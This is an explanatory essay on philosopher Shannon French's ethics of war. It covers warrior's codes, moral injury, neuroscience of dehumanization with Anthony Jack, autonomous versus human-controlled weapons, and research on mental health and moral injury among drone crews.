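# Shannon E. French on remote warfare, moral distance and moral injury in automated combat

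## Shannon French and the argument that a warrior's code protects those who kill

Shannon E. French is an American philosopher who works on the ethics of war and is best known for arguing that limits on killing protect soldiers as well as the people they might kill. After a doctorate at Brown University, she taught for 11 years at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis. In 2008 she moved to Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, where she is a professor of philosophy with a second appointment in law. The university's faculty biography, *Shannon French*, credits her with designing the first master's programme in military ethics in the United States, which she still directs. She has also led the ethics work, or served as a main researcher, on projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She ran the university's Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence for 17 years,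 until the end of 2025. She is writing a book called *Artificial Ethics*; her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) gives its working subtitle as "The Effects of Technology on Human Value(s)".

On the first day of her warrior ethics course at the Naval Academy, Shannon French gave her students, all future Navy and Marine Corps officers, five words ("murderer", "killer", "fighter", "victor" and "conqueror") and asked whether any was a perfect synonym for "warrior". She recounts in *The Warrior's Code* (2001) that they consistently rejected all five, and that some became emotional about "murderer". They wrote that a murderer kills the innocent, or kills out of hate or for gain, while a warrior follows rules. French thinks they were right to care about the difference. In her book *The Code of the Warrior*, she tries to explain what that difference is and what happens to people who no longer maintain it.

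### The argument of *The Code of the Warrior*

French gave the most compact version of the argument in a 2004 lecture at the US Air Force Academy, republished as *The Code of the Warrior* (2017). French begins with the fact that every society condemns murder, and soldiers grow up with that prohibition like everyone else. But their society then trains them for war and gives them a limited mandate to kill, which covers only some people and restricts how, when and why soldiers may kill them. Soldiers who ignore these limits become hard to tell from murderers, and the society that sent them may condemn them for it.

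A warrior's code is French's term for the rules of honour that set those limits. Many codes were never written down. Fighters learned them from epic poems and stories about heroes, and enforced them on one another. A Roman legionary who fell asleep on watch could expect his own cohort to stone him to death. In an interview that Case Western Reserve University summarises, French says that warriors developed such codes for their own protection, and that the codes concern identity more than rules. This history is open to question. The Roman rule about sentries protected the camp, and it is hard to see how it protected anyone's conscience. But French's argument does not require every old rule to have done so. She tells modern soldiers to pick the best from past codes, and says it hardly matters whether the heroes they admire ever lived.

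In modern terms, the line between killing in war and murder depends mainly on distinction, the rule that fighters may attack only legitimate targets, never civilians. Civilians still die in attacks that respect the rule. To separate those deaths from murder, French uses the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which permits an act that will kill innocent people only on four conditions. The act itself must be good or morally neutral, the deaths must not be the means to the good result, the person acting must want only the good result, and that result must matter at least as much as the harm.

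In *The Warrior's Code Today* (2023), the closing chapter of the book's second edition, French illustrates the doctrine with two shootings. A murderer kills a small boy outside his school to hurt the boy's parents. A police officer, firing at a man about to blow up a school bus, kills a boy who has stepped between them. Both boys were innocent, but only the murderer wanted his victim to die.

For French, the cause a soldier fights for does not determine whether he is a warrior. She counts many ordinary German soldiers of the Second World War as warriors, but denies the title to many, perhaps all, members of the SS. She also denies it to al-Qaeda members who target civilians, regardless of how they see themselves. On this usage, "warriors do not murder" is close to true by definition, so historical evidence could not refute it. French does need evidence for her claim that people who cross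 the line into murder suffer for it.

French gives several other reasons for having a code. The obvious one is that it saves innocent lives. Commanders may also hope that restraint will earn their own captured troops good treatment, make peace talks easier, or keep public opinion on their side. She finds these last three reasons unreliable because they can lapse when the enemy does not reciprocate or when nobody is watching. She suggests that the most compelling reason may be that soldiers without a code risk damage to themselves.

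French has increasingly emphasized protection from psychological damage as a reason for warriors' codes. In the 2001 paper it was "one reason", and by 2004 it was probably the strongest. The publisher's description of the 2025 edition, on the Norwegian bookseller Akademika's site, recommends restraint "primarily for the benefit of those doing the fighting". That goes further than the second edition's closing chapter, where a code restrains warriors for their own good "as much as for the good of others".

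If a code protects the person who keeps it, that person has reason to keep it whatever the enemy does. In French's example, nothing the Taliban do to dead Marines could release a US Marine from the duty not to urinate on a Taliban fighter's corpse. She expects weaker enemies to break the rules, since a weak force that accepts limits gives up its best chance against a strong one. She also thinks soldiers find it hardest to hold back against people who have already broken the rules. She tells of a Second World War fighter pilot who watched a German airman kill his friend as the friend hung from a parachute. The pilot forced the German to bail out and then shot him as he hung from his own parachute. More than forty years later, the pilot told French's father that it had felt good, and then admitted that he had cried.

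French got that story second-hand, and one man's memory cannot establish how often such killings leave lasting harm. Her stronger evidence is the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay's clinical work with Vietnam veterans, described below. French has two kinds of harm in mind. One is psychological, such as nightmares and depression, and the other is moral, a loss of pity and shame that a person could suffer without any distress. Her model for moral harm is Achilles in the *Iliad*, dragging Hector's body behind his chariot.

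Moral harm is much harder to test for. French's closing chapter draws on Hannah Arendt's account of Heinrich Himmler, who taught SS killers to treat their revulsion as a burden borne for a great task, so that they pitied themselves and not their victims. It also draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that ordinary people can kill without self-reproach once they see the killing as right. If so, some people who kill wrongly will not feel damaged, at least while they still believe the killing was right. French can answer that their numbness is the damage. That seems a reasonable moral judgment, but surveys of veterans' symptoms could neither confirm nor refute it.

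French does not think the damage is always permanent. A student once asked her whether a warrior who had become a murderer could ever find his way back. She answered that it depended a great deal on whether he rejected what he had done or made excuses for it.

French's *The Code of the Warrior* has had three editions, in 2003, 2017 and 2025. The first ended with the question "Are Terrorists Warriors?", according to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The second edition, French (2017), added a chapter on Saladin and the warriors of Islam and ends with the question of whether war needs a new ethics. French argues that it does not, because the same questions about whom people may kill, where, when and why come up however they do the killing. The third edition keeps that closing question, updates the first and last chapters, and adds a chapter on the Zulu ruler Shaka in which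 French distinguishes a warrior from a strongman. According to the publisher, the book also addresses how a command climate, the ethical tone that leaders set in a unit, can become corrupted.

### Moral injury and PTSD

In the 2004 lecture French spoke of "moral damage", and her later work uses the term moral injury. In *War and Technology*, a 2022 book chapter, she quotes a definition of it as a disruption of confidence in one's own or other people's "motivation or capacity to behave in a just and ethical manner". This harm is lasting, and it follows doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something the person judges wrong. French found the definition in a paper by her student Sara Gaines, who took it from a 2011 article by Kent Drescher and colleagues. Gaines was writing about combat medics, who may have orders not to treat a casualty they feel bound to help and can therefore suffer moral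 injury without having killed anyone.

In *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994), Shay drew on interviews and therapy sessions with American veterans and concluded that the most severe post-traumatic stress followed experiences that were violent and also involved a "betrayal of 'what's right'". French describes his patients as men who believed they had taken part in something dishonourable, either through their own actions or through those of their comrades or commanders. Some could not tell a safe place from a threatening one, or could not trust their own families. Many had trouble with drink, drugs or violence at home. Because these men were in treatment, Shay's work is good evidence of what severe cases have in common, but much weaker evidence of how many soldiers who do something dishonourable become severe cases.

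Shay's formal definition of moral injury is narrower than French's summary. *The Psychology of Killing with Drones*, a Strategy Bridge review of a book about drone crews, gives it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. French's remedy, a warrior's code, would do little for a soldier betrayed by his commander if it governed only the soldier's own conduct, so she holds leaders to it as well. She criticises the torture and indefinite detention that the United States adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and says that leaders who fail to respect the code deprive troops of their "best armor against moral injury".

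Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Moral injury centres on guilt, shame and lost trust, and the Strategy Bridge review points out that it has no full set of diagnostic criteria. One person can have both, and Gaines writes that moral injury makes a person more susceptible to PTSD. The older texts do not clearly distinguish the two, since Shay was explaining post-traumatic stress and French's lecture follows him. Because the conditions differ, PTSD rates among soldiers cannot be used as rates of moral injury.

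French does not claim that a code prevents every moral injury. Her 2022 chapter says that troops can suffer it after targeting mistakes or wrong estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill. The police officer in her school-bus example has not crossed any moral line, yet he would probably carry the boy's death for the rest of his life. A code would let him tell himself truthfully that he is not a murderer, but it might not help him much beyond that.

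### Moral distance

Moral distance is the psychological separation from an enemy's humanity that lets a soldier kill. French usually calls it "emotional distance", and her account relies on Dave Grossman, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who wrote *On Killing*. Grossman uses "moral distance" more narrowly, to mean the conviction that one's own side is in the right. He lists it alongside cultural distance (the enemy is a different and lesser people), social distance (the enemy is of a lower class) and mechanical distance (the soldier sees the enemy only through a screen or a gunsight). French's broader idea covers most of what Grossman divides into these four types.

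French accepts that soldiers need some distance from the enemy. In their chapter *Dehumanizing the Enemy*, French and her colleague Anthony Jack (2015) argue that recruits have to learn to put some powerful moral responses aside for a time to be effective in combat. They call this a moral tightrope. For French, the danger is that this distance becomes a lasting belief that the enemy is less than human, whether a beast or an object.

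A soldier can be physically close to a man, just across a street, and still see him as vermin. A drone operator on another continent watches through a powerful camera and, according to *Drones Risk and Moral Injury*, sees the lethal effects of a strike immediately. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with drone crews in France, concludes that drones contradict the common belief that people kill more readily the farther they are from the target. French leaned towards that belief in a 2004 lecture, where she worried that people who drop bombs or fire missiles from afar can take lives too easily and may come to see their enemies as blips on a screen. But she did not think distance protected them, and concluded that they need a code as much as the infantry do.

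### Who decides to fire

French's later argument about automation depends on keeping apart three ways of dividing the work between people and machines.

In remote operation, a person controls the weapon from far away. A drone crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, often on a different continent from the aircraft. They or their commanders choose the target and decide to fire.

In machine-advised decision-making, software analyses data and makes a recommendation, such as a route or a target, which a person accepts or overrides. French says these systems have "no executive function".

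Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Remote operation and machine advice, by contrast, can both keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each use of lethal force.

You can't tell from the hardware alone which arrangement is in use. With the same drone, a crew could pick out targets on the camera themselves, let software mark people on the ground as probably hostile, or send the aircraft to hunt for targets on its own. Someone who approves every recommendation without checking it can also still be in the loop but decide very little.

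A warrior's code can govern more in some of these arrangements than in others. A remote operator can follow the code or break it, and can suffer for breaking it. A soldier advised by a machine is still responsible for the death but may not have made the whole judgment alone. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody chooses that particular victim, although people built the weapon and switched it on. The same is true of land mines, to which French compares simple autonomous weapons.

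In the second edition's closing chapter, French judges any military technology by whether it interferes with ethical decisions by humans. Autonomous weapons fail this test because they take the human out of the decision, and she does not want "the robot acted alone" to become an excuse after the Nuremberg trials rejected "I was just following orders". Technology that leaves a person in charge can also fail if it makes moral judgment harder. French mentions a former colleague, a Navy pilot, whose best commander ended every mission briefing with "unless it doesn't look right". The commander was explicitly permitting each pilot to judge a target for himself, and French is deeply sceptical of any technology that would take that permission away.

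## How soldiers distance themselves from the people they kill

A pilot who holds fire because something about a target looks wrong is still thinking about the people there, but the same pilot has to be able to kill people on other missions. French explains how ordinary people manage both in a 2015 chapter she wrote with Anthony Jack, a cognitive scientist who uses brain scans to study how people think about one another.

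French and Jack begin with cases where people harm others without needing to defend themselves. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, about two-thirds of ordinary volunteers kept giving what they thought were electric shocks to a screaming stranger because a man posing as a scientist told them to. But obedience can't be the whole explanation. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that murdered Jewish civilians in Poland, and found that men who asked not to take part in the shooting were excused. He concluded that pressure from superiors and comrades would probably not have been enough without propaganda that presented Jews as less than human.

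Soldiers can also be unwilling to kill, even when their own lives are at risk. The best-known evidence comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army brigadier general who reported after the Second World War that only 15 to 20% of soldiers tried to shoot to kill. French and Jack acknowledge that critics have challenged his methods, but say his general conclusion still has significant support, citing a 2002 article by K.C. Jordan titled "Right for the Wrong Reasons". They also repeat Dave Grossman's figures on muskets recovered from American Civil War battlefields. Some 90% were still loaded, about half of those held more than one load, and one held 23. Grossman takes this as a sign of reluctance to kill, but a frightened soldier might also have reloaded because he couldn't tell in the noise whether his musket had fired. Many soldiers probably resist killing, but none of this evidence gives a reliable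 number.

The US military believed Marshall and changed its training. Recruits practised on human-shaped targets until firing became quick and mechanical, and instructors spoke of "neutralizing targets" and avoided the word "kill". According to the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, firing rates rose in Korea and again in Vietnam, but so did combat-related psychological disorders. He thinks Marshall's findings imply that training soldiers to kill means overriding their moral integrity. French and Jack think soldiers can kill in war and keep that integrity, provided they learn the right kind of distance.

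### Two brain networks and four ways of seeing a person

Their argument for this is based on two large networks of brain regions. People use the analytic network (which neuroscientists call the task-positive network) for detached reasoning, focused visual attention and planning movements. They use the empathetic network (the default mode network) to understand what someone else is experiencing. When activity in one network goes up, activity in the other usually goes down. This pattern appears even when people are doing nothing in particular, and researchers have linked disruptions of it to several major mental disorders.

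French and Jack infer that a soldier can't be highly analytic and highly empathetic at the same moment. They think trying to train soldiers to do so would be a mistake, and compare it to breaking your elbow to scratch your own back. Healthy people cycle between the analytic and empathetic networks. After a task pushes them hard into one, they tend to swing further into the other when they rest. A job that needs both kinds of thinking can therefore be healthy if the person switches at the right times.

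Jack's wider theory is that the brain's structure creates a tension between analytic thinking and moral concern. *Why Do You Believe in God?* (2016) calls this the "opposing domains hypothesis". The theory goes further than the finding that two networks tend to alternate. People also use the default mode network when they remember or daydream, so activity there does not by itself show concern for anyone.

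French and Jack distinguish four ways of thinking about another person:

| The other person seen as | Analytic network | Empathetic network |
|---|---|---|
| An object | Barely engaged | Barely engaged |
| A biological machine | Engaged | Not engaged |
| A human being | Not engaged | Engaged |
| An animal | Engaged | Engaged |

Objectification means seeing a person as an object, and it usually comes with indifference. Animalistic dehumanization comes with disgust and takes more mental effort, because someone who despises an enemy still thinks about what they believe and want but refuses to care about their feelings. French and Jack also classify scheming against another person as animalistic dehumanization.

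The scheme draws on two brain-imaging experiments that Jack, Dawson and Norr (2013) reported in *Seeing Human*. In the first, participants looked at photographs while listening to short stories that likened people to animals or machines, or contrasted them with either. The participants were healthy adults aged 19 to 59, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers find way of thinking may enable battle but prevent war crimes*, which also gives examples of the stories. In one animal-like story, a runner on all fours drank from a puddle, while a story contrasting people with animals described a student who turned down an easy chance to cheat in an exam. A machine-like story described an accountant who spent his days alone with spreadsheets, and another contrasted people with machines by describing a basketball player who helped an opponent up from the floor. Participants answered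 a question after each story about how it made them feel, and the animal-like stories made them feel worst.

The first results did not fit earlier research on dehumanization, so the team ran a second experiment closer in design to that research, using pictures of humans, animals and machines instead of stories. In both experiments, when participants saw people as human, activity was relatively high in the empathetic network and relatively low in the analytic one. Stories that dehumanized people by objectifying them lowered activity in the empathetic network but left activity in the analytic network about the same. Stories that dehumanized people by likening them to animals produced high activity in both networks, and brain activity differed from that for their humanizing counterparts mostly in regions people use for mechanical reasoning. Across the two experiments, only one region, in the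 middle of the parietal lobe, was consistently more active when participants saw something human. Neuroscientists regard it as the hub of the default mode network.

These results fit the table fairly well, though the evidence for the "biological machine" row is limited. It comes from three stimuli: scientific descriptions of a working heart, brain patterns and a psychological phenomenon. Unlike the simpler objectifying stories, these descriptions engaged the analytic network.

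These scans took place in conditions very different from combat. The participants were civilians lying safely in a scanner, and a lonely accountant, unlike an enemy soldier, poses no threat. Jack says the evidence shows that objectification "frees up mental resources", but less activity in a brain network doesn't show that a soldier would aim better, decide faster or pick the right target. French and Jack also say that the pattern they associate with hatred, with both networks active, is closer to what researchers see in people with mental disorders than to the healthy pattern. But they say it also occurs in creative thinking and in dealing with malicious people, and they call it only "plausible" that staying in this mode does harm. They add that the pattern is more common in people who are short of sleep. Soldiers in combat often are, so many may slip into it whatever their training.

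Other imaging research partly supports the scheme. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) reviews findings that people show less activity in a region used for social thinking when they look at groups they consider both cold and incompetent, such as drug addicts. These findings may not apply to war, because an armed enemy seems cold but rarely incompetent. Bruneau and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge separately how human and how likeable various groups were. Activity in left frontal and parietal areas tracked dehumanization, while activity in the posterior cingulate, part of the default mode network's hub, tracked liking. The hub region in Jack's experiments may therefore have responded partly to how much participants liked what they saw.

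There is more direct evidence that thinking about someone's inner life makes it harder to harm them. In the experiment described in *The Human Factor* (2012), participants were less willing to sacrifice a fictitious person to save others if they had first thought about that person's mind. The dilemmas were imaginary, but French and Jack would predict the same result.

### Objectify the threat, then see the person again

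French and Jack conclude that militaries should train troops to objectify the enemy during combat. They think that expecting soldiers to consider a man's humanity while killing him asks too much of them and endangers their comrades. Hatred also makes killing easier, but it clouds judgment and makes soldiers underestimate the enemy. Hatred can also reinforce itself. In a 2006 study by Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla, people who learned that their own group had killed members of another group came to see the victims as less human. A unit that has committed one atrocity may therefore find the next one easier.

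Objectification is dangerous too. French and Jack think the Nazi concentration camps probably relied mainly on cold objectification, with officials organising murder as a technical task. This is an awkward example for them, because objectification is also supposed to keep soldiers controlled. They answer that soldiers should objectify people only in response to a particular threat and only while it lasts, and should never objectify a whole people. When an enemy is wounded or surrenders, soldiers should see him as a person again, which French and Jack call re-humanization. Nothing in the brain scans distinguishes a soldier who objectifies an armed attacker from an official who objectifies a family on a train, so keeping objectification within these limits depends largely on a warrior's code.

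French and Jack want troops to learn concrete cues for when to switch, and they suggest that tests of this ability might one day help decide who is fit for combat. They also want soldiers to know more about the civilians around them, and cite the US Army's Human Terrain System, which brought in anthropologists, historians and linguists to teach troops about local cultures. For clinical support for re-humanization, they draw on Jonathan Shay, who wrote that a veteran's self-respect never fully recovers while he can't see the enemy as worthy. Re-humanization can also save lives during a war. At My Lai in 1968, Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers, and he and his crew intervened to rescue survivors. French and Jack cite the ethicist Ted van Baarda, who treats Thompson's empathy as a source of moral courage.

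French and Jack use surgeons as a model for this kind of switching. While cutting, a surgeon does best to think of the patient as a biological machine. This is easier because a drape usually hides the patient's face and surgeons generally don't operate on friends or relatives. But before and after the operation, the surgeon needs empathy to explain the risks or help with recovery. French and Jack say the comparison breaks down because a surgeon hurts a patient to heal that patient, while nothing can make a killing good for the person killed. The soldier can only weigh the killing against the comrades he protected, his duty and the larger purpose of the war.

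The comparison also fails because a surgeon already knows who is on the table, while a soldier applying the principle of distinction often has to work out whether the person in his sights is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. That can require him to read the person's intentions while he is supposed to be seeing an object.

French discussed a related problem in a later article with Jacob Sandstrom, then a law student. In *Military Neuro-Interventions*, French and Sandstrom (2019) examined Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, a DARPA programme meant to help people learn skills such as marksmanship and foreign languages faster by electrically stimulating nerves outside the brain. They worried that a device could improve marksmanship by strengthening the analytic network and suppressing the empathetic one. They compared this to forcing a car to stay in one gear until the transmission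 no longer shifts properly. They acknowledged making a "hefty assumption" that repeated stimulation would make switching between the networks harder, but thought the possible harm serious enough to consider.

They also doubted that the programme addressed the right problem. They suggested that commanders have more trouble with troops choosing the wrong targets and suffering moral injury than with troops missing, and wrote, "We need more discriminating marksmen". If the military was going to alter brains at all, they preferred a method that helped soldiers move between the two networks, which might lead to better decisions in the field and an easier return to civilian life. They described no trial of such a method, and they thought ordinary training was a better use of the money for teaching particular skills. They also listed risks to soldiers, such as the loss of identity a veteran might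 feel if an enhancement ended with military service.

### Empathy in combat, and the problem of control

In *Stoic Warriors*, the philosopher Nancy Sherman suggests instead that troops could build empathy with their enemies by "trading places in imagination". French and Jack see the appeal of this view but consider it naïve and even dangerous. They cite the low firing rates before modern training and the conflict between the two networks, but they are most persuaded by the intuition that someone who feels love for a person while deliberately inflicting suffering on him has "the mindset of an abuser". They don't want soldiers to bring that mindset home.

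This reply is strongest against empathy at the moment of firing, and French and Jack are probably right that empathy would slow a soldier in a firefight. The reply is much weaker against imagining the enemy's life the night before a patrol or after a battle, and French and Jack themselves want soldiers to respect the enemy's culture. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about timing. A soldier deciding whether a distant figure is a threat often has more time than one in a firefight, and imagining the scene from that person's point of view might stop him from shooting a farmer.

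Armies may not be able to control dehumanization at all. French and Jack say leaders should train troops "to only dehumanize certain people in certain ways at certain times". In 2019 another author emailed that passage to Marc, a Vietnam veteran, who laughed and asked whether it was meant as a joke. After basic training in 1970, Marc had become a willing killer within a month of reaching the jungle, in a war where fighters were often hard to tell from civilians. The author doubts that frightened, exhausted and vengeful young people can switch dehumanization on and off precisely, especially when their own military uses slurs that can easily extend to civilians.

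French and Jack could fairly say that slurs are the animalistic kind of dehumanization they want armies to stop using. They also say that most troops already cope with the extreme demands of modern war, and that atrocities are rare compared with the thousands of engagements fought within the law. But a soldier can obey the rules while hating everyone around him, so the rarity of atrocities doesn't show that soldiers are switching in the way they describe. Marc is only one man, but his experience shows how much their proposal would require of an institution that has often taught contempt.

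French and Sandstrom named dehumanization of the self as one of the dangers of suppressing empathy. In *A Survey of Military Combatants to Establish Self-Dehumanization's Construct Validity*, 503 Ukrainian combatants in the current war who had used lethal force answered questions about how they saw themselves. Those who felt more like emotionless instruments were more likely to report a single-minded focus on killing and a desire to commit war crimes. Those who felt more like animals were more likely to report both attraction to violence and distress about it. The survey can't show whether the self-image or the attitudes came first, and seeing yourself as a machine is different from seeing an enemy as an object. Still, it is some evidence against the assumption that coldness keeps soldiers within the rules.

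### What a screen does

In 2004, French worried about soldiers seeing their enemies as blips on a screen. In 2015, she and Jack wrote that this was better than seeing them as beasts but still carried moral risk, because a soldier who has treated people as things may later be horrified by what he has done. In their view, only a psychopath can permanently avoid looking back on a killing with empathy. They noted reports of post-traumatic stress among drone pilots, whose equipment they described as nearly as removed as a video game.

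How much a screen distances soldiers from the people they kill must depend on what it shows and for how long. A symbol on a map hides a person's face, much as a surgeon's drape hides the patient's. But a drone camera can show a man eating with his family for days before a strike, which gives the crew plenty of reasons to see him as a person.

Many critics of drones and autonomous weapons assume that the technology dehumanizes its targets. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that nobody had tested this claim. He and his colleagues had surveyed representative samples of Americans and Israelis, varying how they presented the targets of US drone strikes, in words or in pictures, and whether a human operator or a machine made the decision. Lushenko expected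 that pictures making targets look like objects would affect public support more than words likening them to animals. Neither his article nor the abstract for a June 2026 conference talk, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), gives results.

In Lushenko's earlier studies, changing a target's skin colour, sex or location did little to raise support for a strike. Support was highest when the researchers left such details out, which he takes as a sign that people may be more willing to approve a strike when they know less about the target. In those studies, as in the new one, members of the public said whether they approved of strikes. None of the studies tested how an operator sees the person on the screen.

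French and Jack's account also suggests that an operator's display could prolong objectification, though this is an inference and not a worry they raise themselves. In their scheme, objectification is safe only if it ends, and it ends when a soldier notices a cue, such as a man dropping his rifle. An operator who sees only a symbol, perhaps one that software has already marked as hostile, may never get that cue. With one target following another, a state meant to be brief could last as long as the operator is at work. If French and Jack are right about psychopaths, it would not last forever in most people, but the operator might not think of the dead as human beings until the drive home. Testing this would mean comparing operators who do the same job with different displays.

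## Moral injury among drone crews

A drone pilot who kills someone is in no physical danger and may never have set foot in the victim's country. French and Jack expect some of these pilots to suffer anyway, once empathy returns and they look back on the killing. As evidence that drone pilots suffer, French and Jack cited a February 2013 New York Times report about a US military health study, but the study supports the claim only weakly.

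### What the medical records show

In a 2013 study in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the health records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots between October 2003 and December 2011 with those of 5,256 pilots of conventional aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted 12 kinds of outcome, from PTSD and depression to counselling for relationship problems. The drone pilots had 25.0 new outcomes per 1,000 person-years and the other pilots had 15.9. But the drone pilots had served longer, deployed more often and had more mental health problems beforehand. After Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences and for age, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots. The 95% confidence interval was 0.9 to 1.5, so the drone pilots' true rate could plausibly have been slightly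 lower than the other pilots' or up to 50% higher.

Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse, according to passages from the Times report on the website History of Information. The similar rates are still notable because the drone pilots were working in safety. But only 82 of the 709 drone pilots had never deployed, and most had previously flown conventional aircraft on deployment, so some of their problems may have had nothing to do with drones. Pilots in both groups also had good reason not to report problems, because the Air Force grounds pilots immediately after a mental health diagnosis, typically for at least six months.

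Otto and Webber counted diagnoses and counselling but did not measure moral injury, which is the bigger problem for French's argument. Their figures would leave out a pilot who was ashamed of a strike but told nobody, and would include one who saw a counsellor about a failing marriage.

They also left out sensor operators, who aim the camera and guide the missile. Air Force medical records up to June 2019 cover 6,793 sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators, who handle intelligence during a flight. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments, both groups together were diagnosed with PTSD at 1.32 times the rate of airmen in other jobs, though their overall rate of mental health problems was about the same. Drone pilots had lower rates of mental health problems than other airmen but more sleep disorders. Pilots may differ from their crews because they are selected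 more strictly, or because they have a greater fear of losing their flying status.

Killing may not be the main source of strain. Otto and Webber cite a voluntary survey in which 19.5% of 600 Predator and Reaper crew members reported high emotional exhaustion. Among 264 crew members of the Global Hawk, a drone that carries no weapons, the figure was 33.0%. Long hours and rotating shifts could explain much of the exhaustion.

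Recent research hasn't settled the matter. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, reports that PTSD figures for drone operators vary. It also cites preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than crews who only watch, which is hard to reconcile with the Global Hawk survey. In *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025*, pilots and air crew had the lowest rates of any occupation, but that category is too broad for us to infer much about drone crews.

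Researchers can measure moral injury with a questionnaire. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025) reports that of 504 Swedish veterans who said they had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment, eight (1.6%) scored above the cutoff for moral injury. These veterans were not drone crews, for whom there is no established rate. Christian Enemark points out in *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* that low PTSD rates can't be used in place of a moral injury rate.

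### Watching, striking and going home

Interviews give a better idea of how the work might cause harm. For *The Distance Paradox* (2018), Peter Lee drew on 90 interviews about Britain's two Reaper squadrons, 45 with serving crew members, 21 with former ones and 24 with spouses and partners. He also watched the squadrons at work. In *Avengers in Wrath* (2017), Dave Blair and Karen House wrote from experience of American crews. Blair flew gunships over Iraq before he flew Predators, and House counselled drone crews. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's interviewees for *Not so remote drone warfare*, in July 2020, included a squadron commander, a pilot, a sensor operator and an image operator from France's drone force. None of this work measured moral injury, and Lee says his examples illustrate the idea but do not confirm any cases.

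A British pilot told Lee that a crew might watch one man for weeks, learning when he ate and when he drove to the mosque, and seeing him play with his children. Blair and House call the resulting attachment "cognitive combat intimacy" and say it grows as the picture gets sharper and the crew watches for longer.

Blair and House also think the job demands a kind of empathy. A sensor operator guiding a missile has to guess what the target will do when he hears it coming, which means imagining being him. French and Jack want soldiers to see an armed enemy as an object, but if Blair and House are right about the work, crews may not be able to do it in that state of mind.

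Strikes are physically intense for drone crews. In July 2016 Lee sat behind a British sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute the missile was in the air, then said his heart was "beating out of [his] chest". Almost all of Lee's interviewees described surges of adrenaline, which often began with the first steps towards a strike. Crews might fire a weapon after only one in five or six of these preparations. One crew member found the abandoned strikes harder, because they meant leaving someone alive who might go on to kill.

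Two people told Lee they had reached a point where they could no longer kill even a confirmed enemy in a lawful strike. One of them, a sensor operator Lee calls Jake, could have hit either of two people but not both, and asked himself what right he had to choose which one lived. Jake hated that he had killed people and that he seemed able to live with it. He had noticed in himself something like the loss of feeling that French counts as moral harm.

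A jet pilot usually leaves after dropping a bomb, but a drone crew stays to see what the missile did. British crews have watched a man's wife and children react as others brought them his body. Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the Reaper force to protect soldiers there. In his first strike, his crew destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives and killed several civilians. The crew had the necessary approvals and had acted on the best intelligence available, then watched for hours as people removed the bodies. Jamie told Lee, "You never forget," even though he could truthfully say, like the police officer in French's school-bus example, that he was not a murderer.

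Some of the worst experiences involved no shooting. Eighteen hours after returning from helping on a school trip, a British sensor operator watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. French uses a definition of moral injury that includes failing to prevent a wrong. A warrior's code helps less here, since the operator had no decision to make.

Crews have some control over what they see, and French crews have protected themselves by restoring some of the distance that the camera removed. A French image operator told Vilmer that crews zoom out when a scene becomes too hard to watch, and the commanding officer is supposed to make them if they don't. A sensor operator said that arming France's drones in 2019 had made the pictures easier to bear, because smoke and fire from a bomb hide the bodies. Before that, crews had watched helicopters shoot people.

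American crews may be home within an hour of killing someone. French and Jack regard regular switching between detachment and empathy as healthy, so on their account it isn't obvious why this should be harmful. Blair and House suggest that the harm comes from switching for years with too little rest. Strikes came so fast that crews could not remember everyone they had killed, and debriefings covered the shot's accuracy but left little time for what it meant. The British spouses and partners Lee interviewed generally put the limit at two and a half to three years without an extended break.

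Where an air force bases its crews may matter as much as what they fly. France sent its drone crews to a base in Niger, so they didn't commute between war and family life. One pilot told Vilmer that this removed any ambiguity about being at war. Pilots of crewed aircraft have also had to move between the two. During the 1999 Kosovo war, French pilots flew bombing missions from a base near Venice, ate in restaurants the evening before and had their families to stay. One of them called the arrangement a disaster for both the families and the pilots.

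### Does distance make killing easier?

Many critics have argued that distance makes killing too easy. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned that drone operators might develop a "Playstation mentality". Others put drones at the far end of Dave Grossman's scale, on which killing gets easier with distance. Enemark replies that distance makes killing easier only when it also dulls the senses. A bomber crew over Germany saw fires, while a drone crew can see a wounded man bleed to death. Vilmer adds that many of the worst atrocities of recent decades happened at close range, including the machete killings in Rwanda.

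The interviews make it hard to believe that most crews feel they are playing a game, though one very experienced British crew member described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, and another missed the thrill after leaving. People who agree to talk to researchers may also differ from those who don't. More importantly, what crews feel doesn't show how readily they fire. Interviews can't measure that; researchers would need to compare the decisions of drone crews and other forces in similar situations. Someone could also find it easy to fire and suffer for it later, as French expects.

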